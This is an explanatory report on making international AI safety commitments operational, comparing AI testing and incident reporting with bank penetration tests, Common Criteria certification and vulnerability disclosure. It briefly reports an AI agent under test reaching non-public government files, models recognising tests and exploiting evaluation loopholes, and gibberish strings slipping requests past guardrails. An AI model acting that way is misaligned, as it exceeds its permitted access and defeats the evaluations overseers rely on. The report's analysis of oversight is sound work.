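# Testing, assurance and incident reporting in international AI safety commitments

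## What makes a safety commitment operational

International AI safety commitments are promises that governments and companies make across borders about how they will build, test and use advanced artificial intelligence. They range from voluntary company pledges to, at least in principle, binding treaties. Most of those made since 2023 state principles, such as that developers should test their models and companies should share warnings about accidents. A commitment becomes operational when it also specifies who must do what, by when, how they must prove they have done it, and what happens if they do not.

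### Models, developers and institutes

The commitments concern general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing text to producing images. This is the definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the first AI safety summit in 2023. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

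An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, with little human direction. Asked to repair a fault in a program, an agent reads the code, changes it, runs it and tries again until the repair works. Its risk therefore depends on its passwords, tools and network access as well as on the model inside it, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

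A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop frontier models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable.

Governments also test models themselves, through public bodies set up for this purpose in the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute began as a government taskforce in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, national leaders agreed to link these institutes in a network. According to Digiworld's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes*, members would share findings on models' capabilities, limits and risks, and would monitor harms and safety incidents. The group is now called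 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### Why national rules fall short

A company can train a model in one country, run it on servers in a second and sell it to users everywhere, so the same system faces different rules in each place. If copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leave the company's control, nobody can recall them.

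Agents make the problem more immediate because, with an internet connection, they can reach a computer on another continent in seconds. In 2026, an OpenAI agent under test accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal. The affected country may have no authority over the developer, and may not learn what happened unless the developer or the developer's government tells it.

One government's orders can also affect users in every other country. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. A ministry abroad that relied on either model would have had no say in the decision.

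If governments do not recognise one another's evaluations, a developer may have to repeat the same test in every market. Mutual recognition would avoid this, but each government would have to trust results that it did not produce and perhaps cannot inspect. An agreement on what a test must contain and what evidence testers must keep would make those results easier to trust.

### The forms a commitment can take

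The lightest form of commitment is a company pledge. In September 2026, technology executives signed an accord to "self-police" after a meeting at the White House. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) included a description of the accord as "morally binding", meaning that no court would enforce it.

A political declaration is a joint statement by governments, sometimes together with companies. The same month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued one calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The declaration did not itself make testing mandatory.

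Expert committees write technical standards. One, run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, writes procedures for assessing the performance of machine-learning systems. A standard can specify in great detail how to run a test or what records an agent must leave, but governments have to decide who must follow it, who inspects, and what the penalty is.

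They can do so in national law, or together in a treaty, which binds states under international law. A treaty's central duty can be exact. For example, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from nuclear tests above 150 kilotons.

### Assurance, incidents and enforcement

Assurance is justified confidence, given to someone outside the developer, that a system meets a stated safety claim. Airline passengers have it when an aviation authority has certified the aircraft. *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) explains why assurance is harder to provide for AI. Engineers can usually picture how conventional software will behave and plan their tests around that, but AI systems can react unpredictably to unfamiliar situations. For example, testers found that adding a string of apparent gibberish to a request could get it past a language model's guardrails.

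Assurance evidence consists of the test results, records, arguments and audits that support confidence in an AI system's safety. One example is the log of an evaluation (a structured test) in which examiners tried to make a model write working attack code. A developer can combine such evidence into a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

International reporting needs a more precise definition of "incident" than the everyday sense of an event in which something went wrong. An expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, spent more than 18 months working on one. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure,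 legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. For example, an AI system shutting down part of a power grid would be an incident. If the harm is only potential, the OECD calls the event a "hazard".

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American nuclear missiles that did not exist, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer who received the alarm, chose to ignore it. A duty to report AI incidents can leave out near misses if it covers only actual harm. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server and damages nothing might be an incident in one country, a hazard in another, and not reportable in a third. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* leaves each jurisdiction free to choose which incidents and hazards to address, so adopting the same definitions will not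 by itself make countries report the same events.

Verification means finding out whether a party has kept its commitments. The test ban treaty gained seismic monitoring and on-site inspections in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed, to help the United States ratify it.

Enforcement means the consequences a party faces for not complying. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) divide enforcement measures by timing. Some punish a past breach, through fines, liability in court or removal of a system from the market. Others aim to prevent a future breach by requiring the developer to obtain a licence, submit a safety case or buy insurance before going ahead. Schuett and colleagues expect regulators to need a combination.

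### Six questions

Consider the sentence "Models should be tested." Hardly anyone would refuse to sign it, and hardly anyone could be caught breaking it. Here is a version that someone could break:

> Before releasing a frontier model, its developer must have an evaluator accredited by the national AI institute test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer must send the institute the full results and test logs at least 30 days before release. A developer that releases a model without meeting both requirements must withdraw it and pay 2 percent of its annual revenue.

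The 30 days and the 2 percent are placeholders. What matters is that the longer sentence has an answer to each of six questions.

- Whom does it bind? Here, the developer of a frontier model. Since the frontier moves, a real text would need a dividing line that a company can apply to itself, such as the amount of computing power used in training. A badly placed line can leave a duty with nobody under it. Schuett and colleagues observed in 2024 that an American executive order of the previous year had attached reporting requirements to systems more advanced than any then in existence.

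- What must they do? "Test for safety" gives an engineer nothing to run. Wallin and Reddie call the work of turning broad goals into rules for permitted behaviour the "specification problem", and it is worst for goals such as fairness, which have no common mathematical definition. The longer sentence gets round some of this by naming one ability and leaving the method to an accredited evaluator.

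- By when? Every deadline needs an event that starts the clock. This one counts back from release, and that would have been a mistake in 2026: the agent incidents of that year happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. A reporting deadline counts forward instead, from the moment when a company learns of an incident.

- To whom do they report? The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a channel through which countries send urgent notices of nuclear incidents and ask for help. When Wallin and Reddie described it in 2023, it had more than 1,000 registered users in over 150 countries. They add that an AI equivalent would have to find a place for private companies, because so much of the technology is commercial.

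- With what proof? A press release saying that testing went well and a complete set of logs are both "results". Governments hesitate to demand the logs of others because they do not want to hand over their own. Wallin and Reddie's reply is that methods for checking a system can be shared without the engineering that makes it powerful, and they point out that competing AI companies already publish safety research while guarding their model designs. That works for methods. It works less well for findings, since the result of a cyberattack test is itself information about what the model can do.

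- What follows if they fail? In the example, withdrawal and a fine. Both need an authority with power over the developer, and an institute in one country ordinarily has none over a company in another. An international text must therefore either oblige each government to act against its own companies or give an international body some power of its own.

Current commitments tend to specify who will do what, but not by when or what happens if they fail to do it. In the Paris Call of November 2026, as printed in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), frontier developers undertake to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the clause sets no date or penalty.

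### Binding and specific are separate properties

Putting a vague promise into a treaty may not make it precise. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a standard work on international agreements, describes agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment is legally binding. Precision is the degree to which its rules unambiguously define the conduct they require. Delegation is the degree to which third parties, such as a court or an agency, have authority to interpret and apply the rules and to settle disputes. The agreements the paper classifies show that each dimension can vary independently of the others.

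| Agreement | Legally binding | Specific | Authority given to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Original European competition rules | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 | Low | High | Low |

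Whether a commitment is legally binding does not determine how precise it is. The Vienna Convention was a binding treaty, but most of its substantive commitments were general exhortations. The Helsinki Final Act was not legally binding, yet it was moderately precise about what the signatories should do. Likewise, an AI treaty could leave all six questions open, while a voluntary pledge could settle all of them, including what penalty the company agrees to pay.

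Binding force does not guarantee compliance either. For Abbott and colleagues, a legal obligation exposes a state's conduct to scrutiny under the rules and procedures of international law. They leave compliance out of their definition so that researchers can investigate whether legal form improves it. American and Soviet arms control treaties, which they rate as binding and precise, gave third parties little authority. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles specified which missiles the two countries had to eliminate (ground-launched ones with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres), required exchanges of data every six months and allowed on-site inspections, but it left the response to a breach largely to the two governments.

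An agreement can acquire these properties at different times. The ozone treaties began with a vague convention in 1985, gained precise rules two years later, and then added a procedure for handling non-compliance that, in Abbott and colleagues' judgement, appeared to have had some effect on behaviour. States often start with a soft agreement on purpose. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, find that governments and firms frequently prefer agreements with less precision, weaker obligation or less delegation, even though hard law has advantages.

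### How specific to be

Schuett and colleagues make a serious case against writing everything down at once. They argue that specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but that rules go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes, while principles adapt better. In 2024 they advised starting mainly with high-level principles under close supervision, building up regulators' expertise quickly, and moving towards rules over time. They list the assumptions behind this advice, including that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are immature, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at designing them. They say that anyone who rejects those assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

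Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A treaty that fixed a single test protocol could soon certify models that passed only because they recognised the test.

The objection applies mainly to the second of the six questions, what the parties must do. The deadline for reporting an incident and the recipient of the report do not need to change when a new model comes out. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the right degree of detail differs between requirements, and that some could already be rules. Negotiators could therefore fix the parties, dates, recipients and penalties in the agreement and leave the content of the tests to a technical body that revises it as models change. Such a body would need delegated authority, which many of the agreements in the table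 do not grant.

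## How cybersecurity tests and certifies systems

Cybersecurity has had technical bodies that test and certify systems for decades, and proposals for AI assurance often borrow from them. A bank can hire people to attack its computers. A manufacturer can have a laboratory check a product against written requirements, and a cloud company can have an auditor examine how it manages passwords, staff and backups. Governments accept some of the resulting evidence from one another.

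### Attacking a system with permission

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. The owner and the testers first agree on which systems to test and which methods are off limits. The testers then map the target, look for flaws such as an outdated server or a reused password, and try to exploit them. They rank the flaws in a report and recommend repairs. After the repairs, the testers usually repeat the attacks that worked.

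Such tests often cover a single system. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a handbook for testing financial firms, points out that these tests miss the full course of an attack on a whole organisation. A real attack might begin with a phone call to the helpdesk and end in the payment system. A threat-led test imitates the whole sequence, using the methods of criminals or states likely to target that bank. The bank's security staff do not know that it is a test.

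### A threat-led test, step by step

The UK has run these tests since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can request one as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also ask for one. A test takes nine to twelve months on average, according to the Bank's *CBEST Implementation Guide*.

The regulator starts by naming the services whose failure could harm customers or the financial system. A small control group, the only people in the bank who know about the test, proposes testing the computer systems behind those services. The regulator and the control group then agree what the testers will try to do, such as steal data, alter it or make a system unavailable. The testers work on live systems unless law or ethics prevents it. The bank hires the testers only from a list of accredited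 companies.

For about ten weeks, an intelligence company studies the bank as an attacker would. It looks for exposed servers, leaked passwords and revealing material that staff have put online, and works out who might want to attack. It uses these findings to write scenarios modelled on real attacks, and must always consider a malicious employee and a compromised supplier. The regulator comments on the scenarios at a three-hour workshop before the test attack begins.

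The next phase takes about 14 weeks, including planning the attack, carrying it out and reviewing the results. Each scenario has "flags", or targets that the testers try to capture. Real attackers may have months to prepare and need not obey the law, so if the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network. The testers can then try the inner defences even if the outer ones have held. The control group can halt the test if it threatens a service, and the testers can stop once they are in a position to do serious damage.

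Within about two weeks of finishing the attack, the testers deliver a draft report on how far they got in each scenario. They also tell the bank and the regulator what else they could have achieved with more time. The bank then writes a repair plan, and the regulator reviews it and monitors the repairs for six to twelve months or longer. The test has no pass or fail grade, and the process does not include a second full attack to confirm the repairs.

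The supervisor sees the scope, the intelligence reports, regular progress updates, the findings and the repair plan. It also receives the testers' assessment of how well the bank detected and responded to the attack, which the bank cannot vet first. But the bank removes server names, internet addresses and command lines from the test report before handing it over, so the supervisor can judge the weakness without holding instructions for exploiting it. AI institutes could likewise share findings but withhold such details when the logs of a dangerous-capability test are too sensitive to send abroad.

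### How the EU made the test a legal duty

European Union law requires selected financial firms to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). TIBER-EU provides the method, but the ECB (2025) notes that only the law and its technical standards are legally binding.

Those standards, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), turn the method into operational requirements. After the authority orders a test, the firm has three months to submit its project plan and six months to submit the scope. It must choose at least three scenarios, and at most one may be based on a hypothetical future threat. The attack must last at least 12 weeks. After it ends, the testers have four weeks to report and ten weeks to replay the attack step by step with the defenders. The authority approves the scope, the intelligence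 report and the attack plan, and can reject the testers.

The regulation sets the dates, roles and approvals for each test, but the attacks are based on current intelligence about the firm being tested. An AI agreement could likewise fix the duties and let the tests change.

At the end, the authority signs an attestation that the test followed the rules. It does not certify that the firm is secure. Under TIBER-EU, the attestation records which functions the testers covered, which they left out, how long the attack lasted and whether the firm used its own staff as testers. An authority in another country can rely on the attestation, together with a summary of the results and the repair plan, instead of ordering another test. A centre at the ECB monitors the national versions of the scheme so that authorities have grounds to trust each other's tests.

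### Certifying a product

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating whether a defined computer product meets stated security requirements. The developer writes a "security target", which identifies the product and lists the requirements it should meet. For common types of product, such as firewalls, the developer can start from a "protection profile", a set of requirements for the whole type. As atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) explains, evaluators then check the product against its security target, following a separate manual that sets out the minimum they must do.

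Commercial laboratories licensed by a national authority test the system, and the authority certifies the result. The developer chooses how deeply the laboratory examines the system. The Common Criteria (2022) defines seven assurance levels, each more demanding than the last.

| Level | What the laboratory examines | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Functionally tested | The finished product, its guidance documents and publicly known flaws | No level of attacker specified in the summary |
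| 2. Structurally tested | Also basic design information and a sample of the developer's own tests | Basic |
| 3. Methodically tested and checked | Also fuller test coverage and controls over the development environment | Basic |
| 4. Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Also a more detailed design and part of the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
| 5. Semi-formally designed and tested | Also the full implementation and a modular design | Moderate |

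Level 4 is probably the highest level a company can afford for a product it has already built. Levels 6 and 7 add increasingly formal, mathematical descriptions of the design.

Common Criteria India, the Indian certification scheme, explains that a higher assurance level means only that someone has verified a product's security claims more extensively, not that the product is more secure. If a firewall's security target leaves out remote administration, the firewall could reach a high level without anyone testing that feature. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page indicates that buyers have to read the security target and the certification report to find out what the laboratory evaluated.

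### Accepting another country's certificate

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, member countries accept certificates issued by other members. New Kerala, an Indian news site, reported in June 2026 that 20 members issue certificates and another 18 accept them without issuing their own.

According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products* list, members treat another member's certificate at level 3 or above as equivalent to level 2, unless the product meets a "collaborative" protection profile written by an international technical group. A company could pay for a level 4 evaluation, including a review of its source code, and receive credit abroad only for level 2. Certificates move to an archive after five years unless the issuing body extends them.

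Smaller groups of countries have made their own arrangements. The European Commission built the EU's Common Criteria scheme on an earlier European recognition agreement. A separate agreement, the *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement* published by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, covers the French and German schemes for fixed-length evaluations. The participants commit to keeping their assurance levels comparable and maintaining trust in each other's technical competence.

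These arrangements suggest that a treaty clause on mutual recognition of AI tests would be easier to agree on than the detailed requirements needed to support it. Almost 40 countries share a standard, a manual and a system of licensed laboratories, yet they still limit what they accept from one another unless they have also agreed on detailed requirements for the type of product, known as a collaborative protection profile. Government AI institutes have begun joint tests, but they have no equivalent profile for frontier models.

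### Auditing an organisation

An audit of an organisation's controls examines how it manages security, but does not certify any one product. The best-known international standard is ISO 27001. An organisation seeking a certificate chooses which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to their information, and selects controls to reduce them. An outside certification body reviews the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

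SOC 2, which is more common in the United States, produces a report instead of a certificate. An accounting firm examines a service provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For example, the auditor might check how quickly the provider closed the accounts of a sample of employees who left during that period.

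Neither audit requires anyone to try to break into the company's systems. The company has considerable freedom to decide what each audit covers, so a customer needs to know whether the audit included the service it is buying.

### Evidence on whether they work

Bank tests find weaknesses. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which regulators counted 469 successful attack tactics, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had systems without current security updates, staff who kept passwords in spreadsheets, or helpdesks that did not verify callers' identities.

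These were large, closely supervised institutions, so ordinary oversight had evidently not fixed basic faults. The faults also persist. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as saying their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in foundational defences. That could mean banks are slow to learn from one another, or that each year's tests reach different banks. Until 2023, only the participating firms received the findings, according to the law firm Linklaters (2023).

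The regulators published no comparison with similar banks that had no test, so the count does not show that tested banks suffer fewer real attacks. A test also gives little evidence about a bank's security in the months after it. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called the tests "limited point in time assessments" and wanted automated checks to run alongside them. The ECB itself describes TIBER-EU tests as snapshots.

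Cyber Essentials, a much simpler scheme that the UK government launched in 2014, certifies that an organisation has five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. There is some evidence that it improves outcomes. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. This figure does not come from an experiment, and organisations that seek a certificate may already have been more careful, so it probably overstates the effect of certification.

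Common Criteria has a weaker record. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the American scheme in *Information Assurance* (2006). The auditors criticised the scheme's managers for offering no metrics or evidence that evaluation improved product security, according to Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006). They also found that evaluations took so long that agencies often could not find the products they needed on the certified list. Sometimes the list had only older versions, according to LinuxSecurity's summary of the review. An agency then had to choose between the evaluated version and the one with the latest improvements.

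Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and a prominent critic, was more measured than many. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), he called the scheme sound and saw some benefit in evaluation, but did not think it was worth the cost. Both assessments are nearly twenty years old, and the standard has since changed. But the gap they describe between proof that a laboratory followed a procedure and proof that users are safer applies equally to AI tests.

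### When the audited firm pays

In most of these schemes, the company being examined chooses and pays the examiner, who may want repeat business. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. The intruder created hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar had passed outside audits, yet investigators found outdated software on its public servers and no antivirus protection on the servers they examined. The auditors may have missed these problems because they concentrated on procedures rather than because DigiNotar was paying them.

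Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors check some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of who pays, but it shows that the terms on which an auditor works can change both the report and the conduct of the audited firm.

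Under CBEST, the bank hires the testers, but there are safeguards. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has excluded vulnerable systems, warned its security staff or pressed for a favourable report. The Bank of England also strongly encourages banks to change testers between assessments and gives extra scrutiny to those that do not. EU rules let some firms use their own staff as testers but require them to use outside testers for every third test.

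### Where the certificate analogy breaks down

A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product. The standard distinguishes assurance at the end of an evaluation from maintaining it while the product is in use. AI developers frequently retrain models, change their instructions and connect them to new tools. Conventional software also changes often, but its engineers can usually trace which functions an update affects and retest them. Further training can alter a model's behaviour in areas the developer did not mean to change, so it is harder to know which earlier test results still hold.

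The value of a certificate also depends on the setting in which the system is used. A laboratory might test an agent that can edit code, and a customer might then give the same agent access to a payment system. The original certificate would provide little evidence of what the agent would do with that access.

The most fundamental difficulty is the lack of an agreed specification. A firewall's security target can list the traffic it must block, but nobody has written an equally complete list of what a general-purpose model must and must not do. Wallin and Reddie describe this as the "specification problem". Product certification may still suit some of the components around a model, such as the hardware that protects its weights or the software that confines an agent, because engineers can specify what those components should do.

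Threat-led tests avoid much of this difficulty because the testers need only a list of outcomes that the defenders must prevent, not a full description of correct behaviour. For an AI agent, those outcomes might be reading a file outside its permitted area or sending money without approval, and the testers could use any route they found. An audit of a developer's processes can also work without a fixed specification. However much the model has changed, the auditor can ask whether the company assessed each new version before release, recorded the results and corrected any problems it found.

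Both methods give weaker assurance than the word "certified" suggests. A good process can still produce a dangerous model. Even if skilled testers fail to capture a flag in 12 weeks, a larger number of attackers with more time might succeed.

Secrecy is also harder to arrange for AI tests. The EU regulation requires covert tests because security staff who know about one are likely to be more alert than usual. A bank can solve this by telling only a few people. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, as Bengio and colleagues reported of recent models, so the developer has to make the scenario realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise it as a test, as well as keeping it from staff. Testing on live systems could solve this, but it is dangerous when an agent can reach other people's computers. An AI test would need at least as much containment as a bank test, for which EU rules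 require "kill switches" limiting scope and dates, and forbid testers to add systems without authorisation.

The lack of a pass mark is also a problem for anyone who wants to make release conditional on a test. Bank supervisors can manage without one because they have legal power over the bank and can keep pressing until it has fixed the weaknesses. An AI institute would usually lack that power over a foreign developer.

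## How cybersecurity reports flaws and incidents

Testers miss some flaws, and attackers sometimes break into systems that have passed every test. Cybersecurity also has practices for warning people about a flaw before criminals use it and for reporting attacks to an authority soon after they happen. Proposals for AI incident reporting borrow from both practices.

### The first response team

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer until many stopped working. The internet then had about 60,000 connected computers, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *1988 Morris worm internet's first cyberattack*, and the usual estimate is that the worm reached a tenth of them. Administrators had no agreed place to call. Some disconnected their machines for safety, which cut them off from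 the emails explaining the fix.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, responded by funding a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. Communications of the ACM dates its creation to 14 November, twelve days after the attack. The team collected reports, helped experts work out fixes and passed the fixes on, but it had no authority to order anyone to act.

Other organisations set up their own teams, which then had trouble working together. FIRST, the international forum that response teams founded in 1990, attributes the trouble to differences in language, time zone and conventions. Hundreds of teams now belong to the forum, and EU law requires every member state to have at least one response team.

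### Disclosing a flaw, step by step

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after allowing time for a fix. This is a compromise between publishing immediately, which gives attackers a chance to exploit the flaw before it is fixed, and telling only the maker, who may then take years to fix it.

A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the product's maker or, if necessary, to an outside coordinator, according to CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. A coordinator is most useful when many companies' products share the flaw or when the maker does not answer. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises volunteer maintainers to reply quickly, even if they have nothing substantial to say yet, and to promise only dates they can meet.

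The maker then tries to reproduce the flaw to find out whether it is real and how urgent. This step takes more work now that people use AI tools to find real or apparent flaws. Between July and mid-October 2026, the security team for the programming language PHP published 15 genuine flaws and reviewed more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

While the maker prepares a fix, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, allows 90. The prospect of publication pressures the maker. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. If a maker stops responding, the researcher may publish anyway, although CERT/CC's *An Overview of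 the Coordination Process* recommends sending the maker a draft first.

Developers write the fix in private. They may give advance copies to companies that distribute the software, so that users can install it as soon as the embargo ends. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells maintainers to draw up a list of these recipients beforehand. Adding a recipient gets the fix to more users on the first day but makes a leak more likely.

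Each flaw also receives a public identifier, known as a CVE number, so that makers, administrators and scanning tools can all refer to it in the same way. The US government funds the numbering programme, and that funding came within a day of lapsing in April 2025. The programme's workload has grown. The researcher Jerry Gamblin, quoted in The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open to* (2026), calculated that the first 100,000 numbers took more than 18 years to issue, while the first 100,000 of 2026 took 322 days.

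A severity score from 0 to 10 helps administrators decide which flaws to repair first. It depends partly on whether an attacker needs a password and how much damage a successful attack could do. The basic score does not estimate how likely an attack is.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on roughly 70 percent of websites. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a way to take over a server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A PHP developer had seen the first signs of the fault in 2024, but nobody had found a working attack. The security team could not agree on which fix to ship, and the foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

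The embargo held for ten weeks, until the CVE numbers appeared on online forums on 20 October, two days before the planned release. A consultant who had posted them apologised and said a contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* (2026). The numbers came without technical details, but readers could tell there were flaws to look for. PHP moved the release forward by a day.

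Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The next morning Chainguard, a distributor with an advance copy of the fix, released it more than six hours early (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop*, 2026). Attackers could now compare the repaired software with the old version to find the flaw. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision, saying he had consulted other researchers and released the fix to everyone, not just customers.

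Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that more than 100 internet addresses had used tools named after the flaws by the official release, although some of the traffic from such tools came from people checking their own defences. Details of the flaws may have leaked before the forum posts, since Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, three days before those posts. More than 30 British government services went offline as a precaution, as did government websites in the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and France.

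Three weeks later there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). The true number of break-ins may be higher, because one version of the attack, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, copied passwords from a server's memory without leaving a program behind for investigators to find. Many sites also had no official fix to install, because 73 percent of installations ran unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

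The embargo gave developers time to finish a difficult repair, but it failed at the end because some of the people who heard about the flaws did not know its terms. An embargo is usually an informal understanding, and the main penalty for breaking it is not being told early about the next flaw. Governments that plan to share early warnings about AI would need to attach the restrictions to every message and agree beforehand what happens if a recipient ignores them.

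### A weakness that nobody can patch

Coordinated disclosure depends on someone being able to fix the flaw. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Users cannot patch these weaknesses and have to change to a different method of encryption, which can take a large organisation years. The companies said that the newer "post-quantum" standards did not share the weaknesses, and that they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

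They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail because neither affected any system in use.

A good argument for this secrecy is that naming an algorithm could show a skilled attacker where to look, much as the bare CVE numbers set off a hunt for the PHP flaws. But the secrecy also means that a bank in another country cannot tell which of its systems to replace first, and independent cryptographers cannot check the companies' assurance that the public faces no immediate threat. Without a discovery date, outsiders cannot judge whether the companies' "promptly" meant a day or several weeks.

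Official warnings added to the confusion. On 2 December, three US agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate National Security Agency notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after the US briefed it, according to The Record, so even a close ally relied on the US for the information.

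Reporting a flaw to a government before anyone else raises another problem, because that government may want to exploit it. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. Since 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 Atlantic Council paper that the ministry shares these reports with the country's main civilian intelligence service. An agreement that sends dangerous AI findings to governments would have to limit how those governments could use them, and compliance would be hard to verify.

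### Reporting an attack in stages

Recent laws require companies to send a brief warning or first report quickly and provide details later. A company that has just discovered an intruder rarely knows how the intruder got in or what is missing, so it would have to guess if a complete account were due on the first day.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Deadlines | Status in December 2026 |
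|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive (EU) | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, to a national response team or authority | Learning of a significant incident | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notification within 72 hours, final report a month after that notification | In force through national laws, many of which were late |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product, or of a severe incident affecting its security | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notification within 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, or a month after the notification for an incident | Reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026; most other duties follow in December 2027 |
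| CIRCIA (US) | Organisations in 16 critical sectors, to the cybersecurity agency CISA | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident has happened, or payment of a ransom | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment, then updates | Reporting duties not yet in force |

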